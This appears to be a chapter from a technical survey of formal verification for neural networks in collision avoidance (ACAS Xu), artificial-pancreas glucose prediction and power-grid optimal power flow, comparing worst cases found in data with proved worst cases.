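### What rounding costs

Between grid points, the system gives the output of the nearest grid point, which may be wrong for the actual input. In the tank the effect is small, since a level of 3.4 metres gives a pump rate of 3 instead of 3.4. In the collision table, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, this shifts its position sideways by up to about 1,570 feet, over three times the 500-foot threshold for a near collision.

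Jia and Rinard consider this accuracy acceptable because earlier simulations found that the table worked well when the system always used the nearest entry. Those simulations are evidence about how the table, not the network, performs in typical encounters. The larger network disagrees with the table at about 12,600 grid points, and rounding extends each error to every input that rounds to that point.

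A finer grid reduces the shift. Halving every step would give about 20 million grid points, which the larger network could process in roughly 20 seconds, but the new points have no table entries, so engineers would need a separate specification to judge the outputs there. Like Zakrzewski's grids for fuel gauges, the method suits only networks with a few inputs.

### Searching backwards from a collision

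Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, use rounding to examine whole encounters with the original ACAS Xu networks rather than single advisories. They round the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, not the network's inputs, which they calculate from the rounded values. In these coordinates, a second of flight under a fixed advisory is a linear calculation that a program can run in reverse.

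Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone also keeps a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The search works as follows:

1. Place the intruder at the origin, flying east. Divide all drone positions within 500 feet of it into cells, together with every heading, pair of speeds and last advisory.
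2. For each cell, run the last second of flight in reverse to find all the states that could have led there.
3. Round these earlier states and run the network on each one. Keep only those for which the network gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in a kept state, the system was not yet active, and the search has found a complete path to a near collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the kept states until none remain.

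Step 3 tries the networks for all five possible previous advisories. The first search used cells 500 feet wide, speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells.

If no cell leads back to a starting state, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the program replays the encounter without rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one. The process cannot prove the original system safe, because the two systems may give different advisories between grid points.

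Unlike the backward search, the forward analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer can prove an unrounded system safe, but it may report failures that cannot occur. The backward search is much faster. With the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe with rounding in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 processor-hours.

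### Collisions in the original system

The search over the full range of speeds usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original system had near collisions too. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches from beyond the system's range. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

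In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns the drone back into it. Without the system, the two aircraft would have missed each other. Evaluations of collision-avoidance systems usually compare the total number of near collisions with and without the system, so a good total can hide cases like this one.

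In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

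Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe with cells 250 feet wide and speed steps of 50 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for drones flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and with smaller rounding steps they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

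This proof has little practical value for drones, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. The analysis also checks for near collisions only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could in principle pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to continuous time.

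The collisions are stronger evidence, since anyone can replay them, and random simulation would probably have missed many of them. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each, the batch size the developers had used to test an earlier version. The batches averaged about 17 collisions between aircraft at the same height, but only 0.07 between aircraft at different heights that were closing vertically, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none of the second kind. An acceptance test for vertical encounters based on one such batch would most likely have wrongly passed the system. None of the simulated collisions at different heights involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found the one at 964 feet per second.

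### Keeping the table where agreement is unproved

Rounding a network's inputs makes it behave like a table at every input. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues leave the inputs unrounded and use the table only where they cannot prove that the network agrees with it. They store only that part of the table, which they call a safety net.

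Neighbouring table entries form the corners of a box. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. The network passes if each of these advisories is also the table's advisory for at least one corner. If the verifier finds a disagreement or cannot decide, the box goes into the safety net. In flight, a program first checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's entries. Otherwise, it runs the network.

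In the tank example, a verifier with looser bounds makes the safety net store more boxes. There are ten one-metre boxes between the recorded levels, and a pump rate is acceptable if it lies between the table's rates at the two ends of its box. The original network passes this test everywhere except between 3 and 4 metres, where the spike is. Affine arithmetic proves that it passes in the other nine boxes, so the safety net needs to store only one. Plain interval arithmetic proves this only for the three boxes below 3 metres. Between 4 and 5 metres it gives limits of −76 and 85, although the true output stays between 4 and 5, and its limits for the five boxes above are equally wide. The safety net would then store seven boxes, six of them unnecessarily.

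Both versions are safe. With the loose limits, an ordinary acceptance test would reject a network over six harmless boxes, but here they only require extra memory. The design works only if a trusted table exists and the aircraft has room for the necessary part of it.

Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, each covering a range of the intruder's distance, direction and heading. They first used DeepPoly, whose linear bounds are fast to compute but leave some boxes undecided, and then passed those boxes to the slower verifiers Reluplex and Planet. For each of the three network designs, the first stage took about 15 minutes and the second took 48 to 63 hours. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn. Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store, and the failed boxes needed far less memory than the networks.

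The guarantee assumes that both aircraft fly at the same height and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues say that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", but this does not prove the guarantee for other speeds. Covering the full range of speeds would take 121 times as many boxes, about 37 million. At the same pace, the second stage would take most of a year without more processors.

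The rule for agreement is also loose at the boundaries between advisories, where a wrong choice is most likely. In 87 per cent of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the rest, it may give any of the corner advisories at any point. If one corner has "strong left" and another "strong right", the network passes even if it alternates between them inside the box.

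### Checking every grid point instead

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, combines a safety net with rounded inputs. The researchers run each network at every grid point of the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gives a different one. In flight, the software rounds each input to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored advisory if there is one and runs the network otherwise. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is.

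Christensen and colleagues applied this approach to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer's open-source systems. Because the networks only need to reproduce a finite table, the team trained and tested them on the complete table. Overtraining, which Zakrzewski considered the main danger for fuel gauges, is harmless here because the networks never receive an input between grid points.

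They also compared network designs, since a more accurate network leaves fewer corrections to store. Three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. For small networks, training only on the best advisory instead of the scores of all the advisories reduced the share of corrections at least tenfold. The final systems had these sizes:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
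| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Computing an advisory takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, and the system needs only one per second. Both versions would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their memory use with the 4 gibibytes that a table-based ACAS X requires.

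This comparison makes the saving look larger than it is. The VerticalCAS table is 1.22 gigabytes because it stores nine scores for each grid point. The new system gives only the best advisory at the nearest grid point, which fits in one byte. A plain list of the best advisories would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS and 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than the networks and corrections together in both cases, and would match the table's best advisory at every grid point without any network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VerticalCAS version of the new system to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would also shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

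Compression matters more for full-size systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the complete ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table that one network replaces, which is over a gigabyte per part even at one byte per point. Their own systems fix both speeds and cover a shorter range, so nobody yet knows how many corrections a full-size network would need. The researchers warn that a production system would be considerably larger.

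### Guarantees at points and guarantees over boxes

The two safety nets prove different statements, and neither implies the other. If Christensen and colleagues' method checked the original tank network, it would find the correct rate at all eleven levels and store no corrections. The system is safe as long as the software rounds every reading to a whole metre. If a later update removed the rounding, the spike would become reachable, and the earlier check would not have revealed it. Damour and colleagues' method would find the spike and store the box from 3 to 4 metres, so its guarantee does not depend on rounding.

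The box method allows the network to differ from the table at some grid points. For example, the network may advise "weak left" at a corner where the table has "clear of conflict" if every proved box that shares that corner has "weak left" at another of its corners. Checking the network against the table at every grid point would find and correct this.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of 100 per cent correctness applies only to grid points. The original systems interpolate the table's scores between entries, whereas theirs uses the nearest entry, so the two can give different advisories for the same encounter even though they agree at every grid point. The team leaves proofs over continuous regions to future work, but such a proof would matter mainly for a version without rounding, because their system never runs the network between grid points. The rounded version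 still needs evidence that the nearest entry is good enough, and a search like Bak and Tran's could supply some of it.

Both designs also rely on the table being correct. If the table leads to a collision in some encounter, a system that matches it exactly will too. Bak and Tran examined the networks but not the table, so their results don't show how many of the collisions the table would also produce.

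### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

Matching the table is useful for certification because the authorities already accept the table. Damour and colleagues set out the whole reasoning as an assurance case of about 120 elements, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. They relied on agreement with the table and also planned simulations that compare the network-based system with the original. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) develops such arguments into reusable patterns for a standard that a joint European and American industry group is preparing.

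EASA published its own objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Christensen and colleagues match their method to eleven of them and consider three especially important:

- LM-04 asks the applicant for measurable generalisation bounds, the limits on error for new inputs.
- LM-10 asks for checks of the trained network against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same checks on the final version of the network once it is part of the larger system.

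According to the concept paper, statistical generalisation bounds are often too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the system with the table at every grid point, count all the errors, and provide a correction for each one, so the difference between training and use is exactly zero. The same count is the evidence for LM-10 and IMP-11, because the table is the requirement.

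The argument is convincing for LM-10 and IMP-11, provided that the requirement is to match the table at its grid points. For LM-04, the zero depends on the rounding step. The aircraft still meets encounters that lie between the table's entries, and the error for each is now the difference between the nearest entry's advisory and the right one. Comparing the system with the table at the grid points does not measure that difference.

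The claim about LM-12, which requires the trained network to be stable throughout its operating range, is weaker still. Christensen and colleagues treat stability as a by-product of checking every grid point. But halfway between two grid points with different advisories, an arbitrarily small change in a sensor reading can switch the system from one advisory to the other. Checking the grid points does not show how often this happens in flight or whether it matters.

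The researchers made this mapping themselves, and the objectives are still changing. EASA has opened a third issue of the concept paper to a ten-week consultation, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for individual areas of aviation. According to Christensen and colleagues, the new draft splits LM-04 into one objective for bounds estimated in advance and another for bounds verified afterwards. They claim to meet only the second, because their count requires a finished network.

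## Blood-glucose predictors: when patient data omits the dangerous combinations

Each collision-avoidance network approximates a table, so engineers can look up the correct advisory at every grid point. No such table exists for a network that predicts a patient's blood glucose. It is trained on patients' records, and doctors cannot safely fill the gaps in those records by experiment, because the missing cases include people taking large doses of insulin without eating.

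People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas automates their treatment with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that predicts the patient's glucose and chooses the next dose. The usual target for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin pushes glucose below this range and can cause coma or death. Commercial pumps do not deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the device cannot undo an overdose and the patient has to eat or drink something sugary in time.

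### Insulin and food in the same records

Patients usually take a large dose of insulin, called a bolus, just before a meal. The food soon raises their glucose, while the insulin takes one to two hours to bring it down. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) points out that meal records are often unreliable or missing, so a network may receive the insulin doses without the meals and learn that insulin raises glucose.

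Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that over the next hour each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 2 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 10 mg/dL. The patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. A meal of 40 grams then comes with 4 units, and glucose rises by 80 − 40 = 40 mg/dL. In every record the rise is 10 mg/dL per unit of insulin, so the formula

rise = 10 × insulin

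fits the training data without error, and fits test data from the same patient equally well. The true effect of insulin has the same size and the opposite sign.

A controller that uses this formula to raise the patient's glucose from 60 to 100 mg/dL orders 4 units of insulin. Without food, that dose lowers glucose to 20 mg/dL, which is life-threatening.

A formula whose predictions cannot rise with insulin fits the records less well. In the records, glucose rises by 20, 40 and 60 mg/dL after doses of 2, 4 and 6 units. The best such formula predicts a rise of 40 mg/dL for every dose, with a root-mean-square error of about 16 mg/dL. It is still the safer predictor, because it never predicts that more insulin will raise glucose, so a controller relying on it has no basis for treating low glucose with insulin.

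Adding carbohydrate as a second input would not be enough. The two inputs are always in the same ratio, so "2 × carbohydrate − 10 × insulin", "1 × carbohydrate" and "10 × insulin" all fit the records perfectly. Only a record that breaks the patient's rule, such as 6 units with 40 grams, would distinguish the formulas. Real patients do misjudge doses and also take insulin without food to correct high glucose, so their records contain some of the missing combinations, but few at low glucose.

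### Three networks with similar accuracy

Kushner and colleagues used clinical trial records that covered an average of about 38 days per person, from participants aged 11 to 57. The paper gives both 24 and 29 as the number of participants. Each network receives seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, at five-minute intervals over the last 30 minutes, and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The researchers removed sequences with a meal between the last input and the predicted time. This reduces confusion between the effects of food and insulin, but an earlier meal may still be raising glucose, and some meals go unrecorded.

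The comparison covered three network designs and a forecast that glucose will stay the same. M1 is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons. In M2, some first-layer neurons receive only glucose readings and others only insulin doses. M3 has the same layout as M2 but restricts the signs of some weights.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | 46 | 47 | 46 | 56 |
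| Predictions within 20% of the true value | 63% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| More insulin never raises the prediction | violated | violated | proved | true, as it ignores insulin |

An acceptance test based on accuracy would slightly favour M1 and not reveal the violations. The differences in accuracy show that test error is a poor guide to this danger, but they are too small to show that more accurate networks are generally more dangerous.

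### A specification that compares two doses

The specification in the last row, monotonicity, requires that predicted glucose not rise when one insulin dose increases and every other input stays the same. This rule comes from physiology, so it applies even where no patient record gives the correct glucose value.

To check the rule, Kushner and colleagues compare two copies of the network. Both receive the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is larger by ε in the second, where ε is between 0 and 0.1 units. The verifier computes a range that contains every possible value of z, the second prediction minus the first. The researchers call this step range propagation. If the upper end of the range is 0 or less, the rule holds for that dose. Larger increases can be split into steps of at most 0.1 units, so the proof covers them too.

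The region allows glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the limits of the sensor, with a change of at most 25 mg/dL between consecutive readings. The tested dose ranges from 0 to 5 units. The other six doses stay between 0 and 0.1 units, the usual range for the background insulin that a pump delivers all day. The verifier repeats the check for each of the seven dose positions.

Bounding the two copies separately would run into the dependency problem. If the prediction is 200 − 10 × insulin, interval subtraction gives limits of −50 and 50 on z, although the true limits are −1 and 0. Kushner and colleagues therefore put both copies, with their shared inputs, into one mixed-integer linear program. Such programs commonly represent a ReLU with input s, which lies between l < 0 and u > 0, by an output y and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

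y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = s, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Two copies of M1 need at most 32 switches. The solver finds the largest z, to within small numerical tolerances, and the inputs that produce it. If that z is positive, those inputs are a counterexample.

### Bounding the slope

The rule can also be checked with a single copy of the network, by proving that the prediction's slope with respect to each insulin dose is never positive. Kushner and colleagues state this condition but note that a ReLU network has no derivative at its bends. The check still works in principle, because the graph has no jumps and so never rises if every straight piece is level or falling.

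In a network with one hidden layer, each active neuron contributes its input weight times its output weight to the slope. Take this predictor for an insulin dose x between 0 and 5 units:

F(x) = 200 − 30·ReLU(x) − 30·ReLU(x − 1) + 40·ReLU(x − 2)

F has a slope of −30 up to 1 unit, −60 from 1 to 2 units and −20 after that, so it meets the specification. Over the whole range, the first neuron is active and the other two are undecided. The slope bound is therefore [−60, 10], which does not prove the rule. The slope could reach 10 only if the third neuron were on while the second was off, which is impossible.

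Splitting the range at 2 units gives slopes between −60 and −30 below that point and exactly −20 above it, which completes the proof. Slope bounds take little computation. The two-copy program is larger, but it links the neurons through their shared inputs and also gives the size of the worst violation.

### Where the networks break the rule

In M1 and M2, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The worst case in M2 involved the dose from 15 minutes earlier. In the first published counterexample, glucose jumps between 151 and 176 mg/dL before falling to 77, a pattern that Kushner and colleagues say is rare in real patients.

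They therefore ran a second check, which held the glucose readings fixed at each of 10,800 recorded sequences and let only the insulin doses vary. The largest violations were nearly the same. In one sequence, where the patient's glucose falls from 81 to 43 mg/dL, raising one dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raises M2's prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

This sequence also shows a weakness in the first check. Glucose fell from 72 to 43 mg/dL between the sequence's last two readings, a drop of 29, but the first check allowed a change of at most 25. The limits were meant to include every plausible history, yet they excluded one that a sensor had recorded. Even if the 43 reading was a sensor error, the network could receive similar errors in use.

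Kushner and colleagues conclude that the violations are not edge cases, but their evidence supports a weaker claim because they report only the largest violation across all the sequences, not how many sequences have one. A single sequence out of 10,800 could produce the same maximum. The solver also chose the insulin doses freely, so the full combination of glucose and insulin may never have occurred.

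The violations were smallest when glucose was between 180 and 300 mg/dL, and much larger in the normal and low ranges. The researchers suggest this is because about 48 per cent of the training readings were high and only 6 per cent were low, and because patients with high glucose often take insulin without food, so those records show insulin lowering glucose. The networks are therefore less reliable at low glucose, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

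Raising the limit on the tested dose to 10 units, well above the largest recorded dose of 5.17, did not make the worst cases worse. They occur at small doses, so rejecting only inputs outside each variable's recorded range would not prevent them.

Kushner and colleagues warn that a controller could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin, but they did not run the networks in a controller. A dose from 15 minutes ago can no longer be changed, so M2's worst violation would matter mainly to a controller that plans several doses ahead. How often the violation would lead to a harmful dose is unknown.

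### Making the rule hold by design

In M3, the weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer must be zero or negative, and the weights in later layers must be zero or positive. More insulin therefore cannot raise the sums in the first layer. ReLU and the later layers preserve this order, so more insulin cannot raise the prediction either. After each training step, the program sets any weight with the wrong sign to zero.

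The rule then holds for every input, including two large doses within half an hour, which the two-copy check excluded. It also holds under floating-point rounding, as long as the software always adds the terms in the same order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. M3 has the same root-mean-square error as M1, but its share of predictions within 20 per cent of the true value is two percentage points lower.

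The sign limits also exclude some acceptable functions. For a fixed glucose history, each further unit of a dose never lowers M3's prediction by more than the previous unit did. M3 therefore cannot reproduce the example F, which meets the specification but falls faster between 1 and 2 units than below 1 unit.

Monotonicity alone does not make a predictor safe. The no-change forecast satisfies it while ignoring insulin, and M3 responded less strongly to insulin than M1 and M2. If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL but the network predicts a fall of 20, a controller using it to bring glucose from 200 to 120 would order 4 units instead of 2, and glucose would fall to 40. A stricter specification could require a minimum fall for each extra 0.1 units, and the two-copy check could test it.

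### An assurance case with fixed thresholds

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) uses formal verification as evidence in an assurance case for an artificial pancreas. The argument treats the controller and the predictor separately. The controller must be safe if the predictions are correct, and the predictor needs its own evidence.

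The network receives an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data and predicts the next 30 minutes. On data from 20 simulated patients, its error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. The errors in the Kushner study were much higher, but simulated patients are easier to predict and this forecast is half as long.

Despite this accuracy, the network violated every property that Bagheri and colleagues checked over the full ranges in the data. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. For example, they proved that the network would predict glucose above 200 mg/dL after a 20-gram meal if all twelve past readings were exactly 180. The proof failed when the readings could lie anywhere between 180 and 183. A larger network passed this test but failed another that the smaller one had passed, and one of its proofs took 16 days.

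These violations are weaker evidence of a faulty network, because a correct predictor could also break some of the properties. One property requires glucose to stay outside the healthy range after a large dose and be inside it at the last predicted time. A patient whose glucose stays healthy throughout would violate it. The insulin property requires glucose to stay below a fixed limit after a dose. Whether that is reasonable depends on the starting level. A network can also satisfy this property while predicting higher glucose for larger doses. Comparing two doses for the same patient history avoids both problems.

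### Physiological models from 2025 and 2026

Two later models build more physiology into the network, but neither comes with a proof that more insulin never raises the final glucose prediction.

Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, built simulators of 394 individual patients. The simulators share ten small networks, which calculate how fast quantities such as insulin under the skin and glucose in the blood are changing. The team trained these networks on 323,400 simulated days, including days with doses that were too large, too small or late. Simulated data can include combinations that would be dangerous to collect from patients, but networks trained on it also learn any errors in the simulation.

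The researchers used the two-copy check to compare each small network with the corresponding physiological equation. For example, a higher infusion rate must increase the rate at which insulin builds up under the skin. Two of the ten networks passed. The outputs of the other eight sometimes moved in the wrong direction, but by amounts the researchers consider insignificant, at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose.

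The whole model may break the rule even if each part responds in the correct direction. In the equations, insulin moves glucose from the blood into the tissues, and some of that glucose flows back. The first flow lowers blood glucose and the second raises it, so the signs of these effects alone do not determine the combined effect.

Each simulator also has a larger network, trained on two weeks of one patient's real data, which corrects the rate of change of blood glucose. The published checks do not cover this network, and its inputs include the current effect of insulin, so it could reverse the direction of insulin's effect that the shared part gets right. It also learns from the kind of records in which insulin and food occur together. Much of the simulators' accuracy comes from this network. The real patients' glucose was in the target range 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1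 per cent for the complete simulators and 65.6 per cent for the shared part alone.

De Carli, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided recurrent neural networks for glucose–insulin dynamics modeling*, use a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Separate compartments process insulin and meals, and a third combines their outputs to predict glucose. The insulin compartment never receives meal data, so its estimate of the insulin still active in the body cannot depend on food. In an earlier version with a single compartment, meals did affect this estimate.

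The direction of insulin's effect on glucose has no such guarantee, because the third compartment can combine the signals with weights of either sign. Training only encourages the correct direction, by penalizing the network when it departs from a simple physiological model. De Carli and colleagues tested the trained network by simulating a dose of insulin and a meal. Predicted glucose fell after the insulin and rose after the meal for all ten virtual patients, but this test covers only a few input sequences.

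## Power-grid networks: the worst case over the whole range against the worst case in the data

Unlike doctors, who cannot safely collect the records that a glucose predictor lacks, power engineers can calculate the correct answer for almost any electricity demand, so they can produce as many training examples as they have time for. Yet even 100,000 examples can badly understate a network's worst output. Studies of power-grid networks measure the gap by comparing a network's worst output on the data with its proved worst output over the whole input range.

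### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the problem of deciding how much power each generator should produce so that production matches demand, every generator and line stays within its limits, and the cost is as low as possible. The exact equations, for alternating current (AC), multiply voltages and currents together and are hard to solve, so grid operators often use a linear approximation called DC power flow. Neural networks trained on solved examples are faster still, by a factor of about 100 in one study cited in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020).

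The network receives the demand of each load, such as a town or a factory, and predicts the output of every generator except one. That one, the slack generator, supplies whatever power is still needed, so errors in the predicted outputs can add up in its output.

Suppose that total demand d lies between 60 and 100 megawatts (MW) and that a cheap generator can supply up to 80 MW. The best plan uses it alone up to 80 MW and covers the rest with an expensive slack generator. Engineers solve the problem for demands of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW, and this network gives the correct output of the cheap generator for all five:

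A(d) = d − 2·ReLU(d − 85) + ReLU(d − 90)

At a demand of 85 MW, however, the network assigns 85 MW to a generator that can supply only 80 MW. The worst violation over the whole range is 5 MW, although there are none in the data.

### Finding the exact worst case

Venzke and colleagues turn the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program, using the same ReLU constraints that Kushner and colleagues used for glucose predictors. Each ReLU has a switch, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The constraints also include a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the ReLU's input, both calculated by interval arithmetic. For demands from 60 to 100 MW, the first ReLU in the example has limits of −25 and 15, and the second has limits of −30 and 10. A ReLU whose limits are on the same side of zero needs no switch, because it is always on or always off.

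The solver looks for the demand that makes A(d) − 80 as large as possible:

1. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Each ReLU can then have any output inside the triangle described for collision-avoidance networks, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. The maximum is 11.25 MW, at a demand of 85 MW, because the second ReLU can contribute 6.25 there although its true output is 0.
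2. Running the real network at 85 MW gives a violation of 5 MW. The true worst case therefore lies between 5 and 11.25.
3. The solver splits on the second switch. With that ReLU off, the maximum is 5. With it on, demand is at least 90 MW and the maximum is 0. The upper limit falls to 5, so the answer is exact.

The difference between the two limits is the optimality gap. If the solver runs out of time after step 2, the lower limit is a violation that a known demand causes, and the upper limit is still a formal bound. An acceptance test has to use the upper limit, so stopping early can cause a false rejection but never a false admission.

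Tighter limits l and u shorten the search. Limits of −100 and 100 for the second ReLU would also be correct, but step 1 would then give 52.5 MW instead of 11.25 MW. Venzke and colleagues therefore start from interval arithmetic and tighten the limits twice. They find each neuron's lowest and highest values first with fractional switches, then with whole ones. This took 3.4 minutes on average on a laptop, compared with 1.4 minutes for the final searches.

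Every undecided ReLU adds a switch, and n switches have 2^n combinations. The solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but solving time still tends to grow exponentially with n. A wider input range makes this worse because it widens the gap between l and u, leaving more ReLUs undecided. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) reports that wider demand ranges are harder to verify.

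### Seven grids

Venzke and colleagues tested seven standard grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary separately between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. The researchers sampled 100,000 demand patterns from this range, solved the DC problem for each, and used 80 per cent of the results for training. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The table gives the largest violations in MW, averaged over five networks per grid:

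| Buses | Loads | Generator limits: worst in data | Generator limits: proved worst | Line limits: worst in data | Line limits: proved worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
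| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On average, the proved worst case was 6.7 times the worst case in the data, and for line limits on the 118-bus grid it was 32.7 times. If an acceptance test allowed violations of up to 5 per cent of a grid's maximum demand, the average results for all seven grids would pass based on the worst cases in the data, but those for the three largest grids would fail based on the proved worst cases.

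For generator limits, the ratio rises from 1.1 with three loads to 7.7 with 199. The worst cases lie at the edges of the allowed range, and random samples rarely have many loads near an edge at once. If the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid were equal in size, nearly all of 100,000 independent samples would have a total demand between 75 and 85 per cent of the maximum. The data would then contain almost no examples of the whole grid under heavy or light load, even though each load covers its full range.

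The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks. In 24 of the 35, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus. Small errors in individual predictions can therefore add up to a large error in one place.

Some of the worst demand patterns may never occur. Neighbouring towns usually peak at the same time in the evening, but the box allows one to be at 100 per cent while the other is at 60. Mixed-integer programs can include any linear condition on the inputs, so they can exclude such patterns by, for example, limiting the difference between two loads. Venzke and colleagues included such conditions in their general method but used a plain box in their tests, so the proved figures may overstate the worst case for real demand.

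The figures could also be too low because, to save time, the researchers removed the switch of every ReLU that was always on, or always off, throughout the training and test data. This fixed 56.5 per cent of the ReLUs on average. But a ReLU that is on for every example may be off somewhere in a gap, and the program then skips that part of the range. In the example network, the second ReLU is off at 60, 70, 80 and 90 MW, and only the example at 100 MW shows that it can turn on. Unless l and u separately prove that the fixed ReLUs cannot change state, the result is a formal bound only where the fixed states hold. The comparison with the data is still valid, because each reported maximum comes from an input that the program found.

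### Distance from the best plan

Venzke and colleagues also bounded how far the predicted plan can be from the cheapest one. This requires the program to contain the cheapest plan as well as the network. The program represents that plan by a set of conditions, each stating that either a generator or line is exactly at a limit or that limit has no effect on the cost. Each condition needs its own switch, so the 118-bus grid needs about 410. The searches took 25.6 minutes on that grid, compared with an average of 0.3 minutes on the four smaller ones. On the two largest grids, the solver could not close the optimality gap within three hours.

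For the 118-bus grid, a generator's predicted output could differ from the best plan by up to 266 per cent of its operating range, compared with at most 35 per cent in the data. Yet the predicted plan's cost never exceeded the best plan's by more than 1.6 per cent of the full-load cost. Low cost is weak evidence of a good prediction, because a plan that breaks the limits can be cheaper than any plan that respects them.

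### Lowering the worst case

Because the worst cases lie at the edges of the range, Venzke and colleagues checked the same networks on narrower ranges. When each load could vary only from 68 to 92 per cent, every proved worst case on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell to less than a fifth of its original value. They recommend training on a wider range than the network will face in use.

This is difficult at the upper end, where the researchers did not sample loads above 100 per cent because the DC problem often has no solution there, and so no correct plan to learn from. Narrowing the range of use instead requires another method for demands outside it. With 99 independent loads, practically every pattern in the original data has at least one load outside 68 to 92 per cent, so the other method would handle almost every case.

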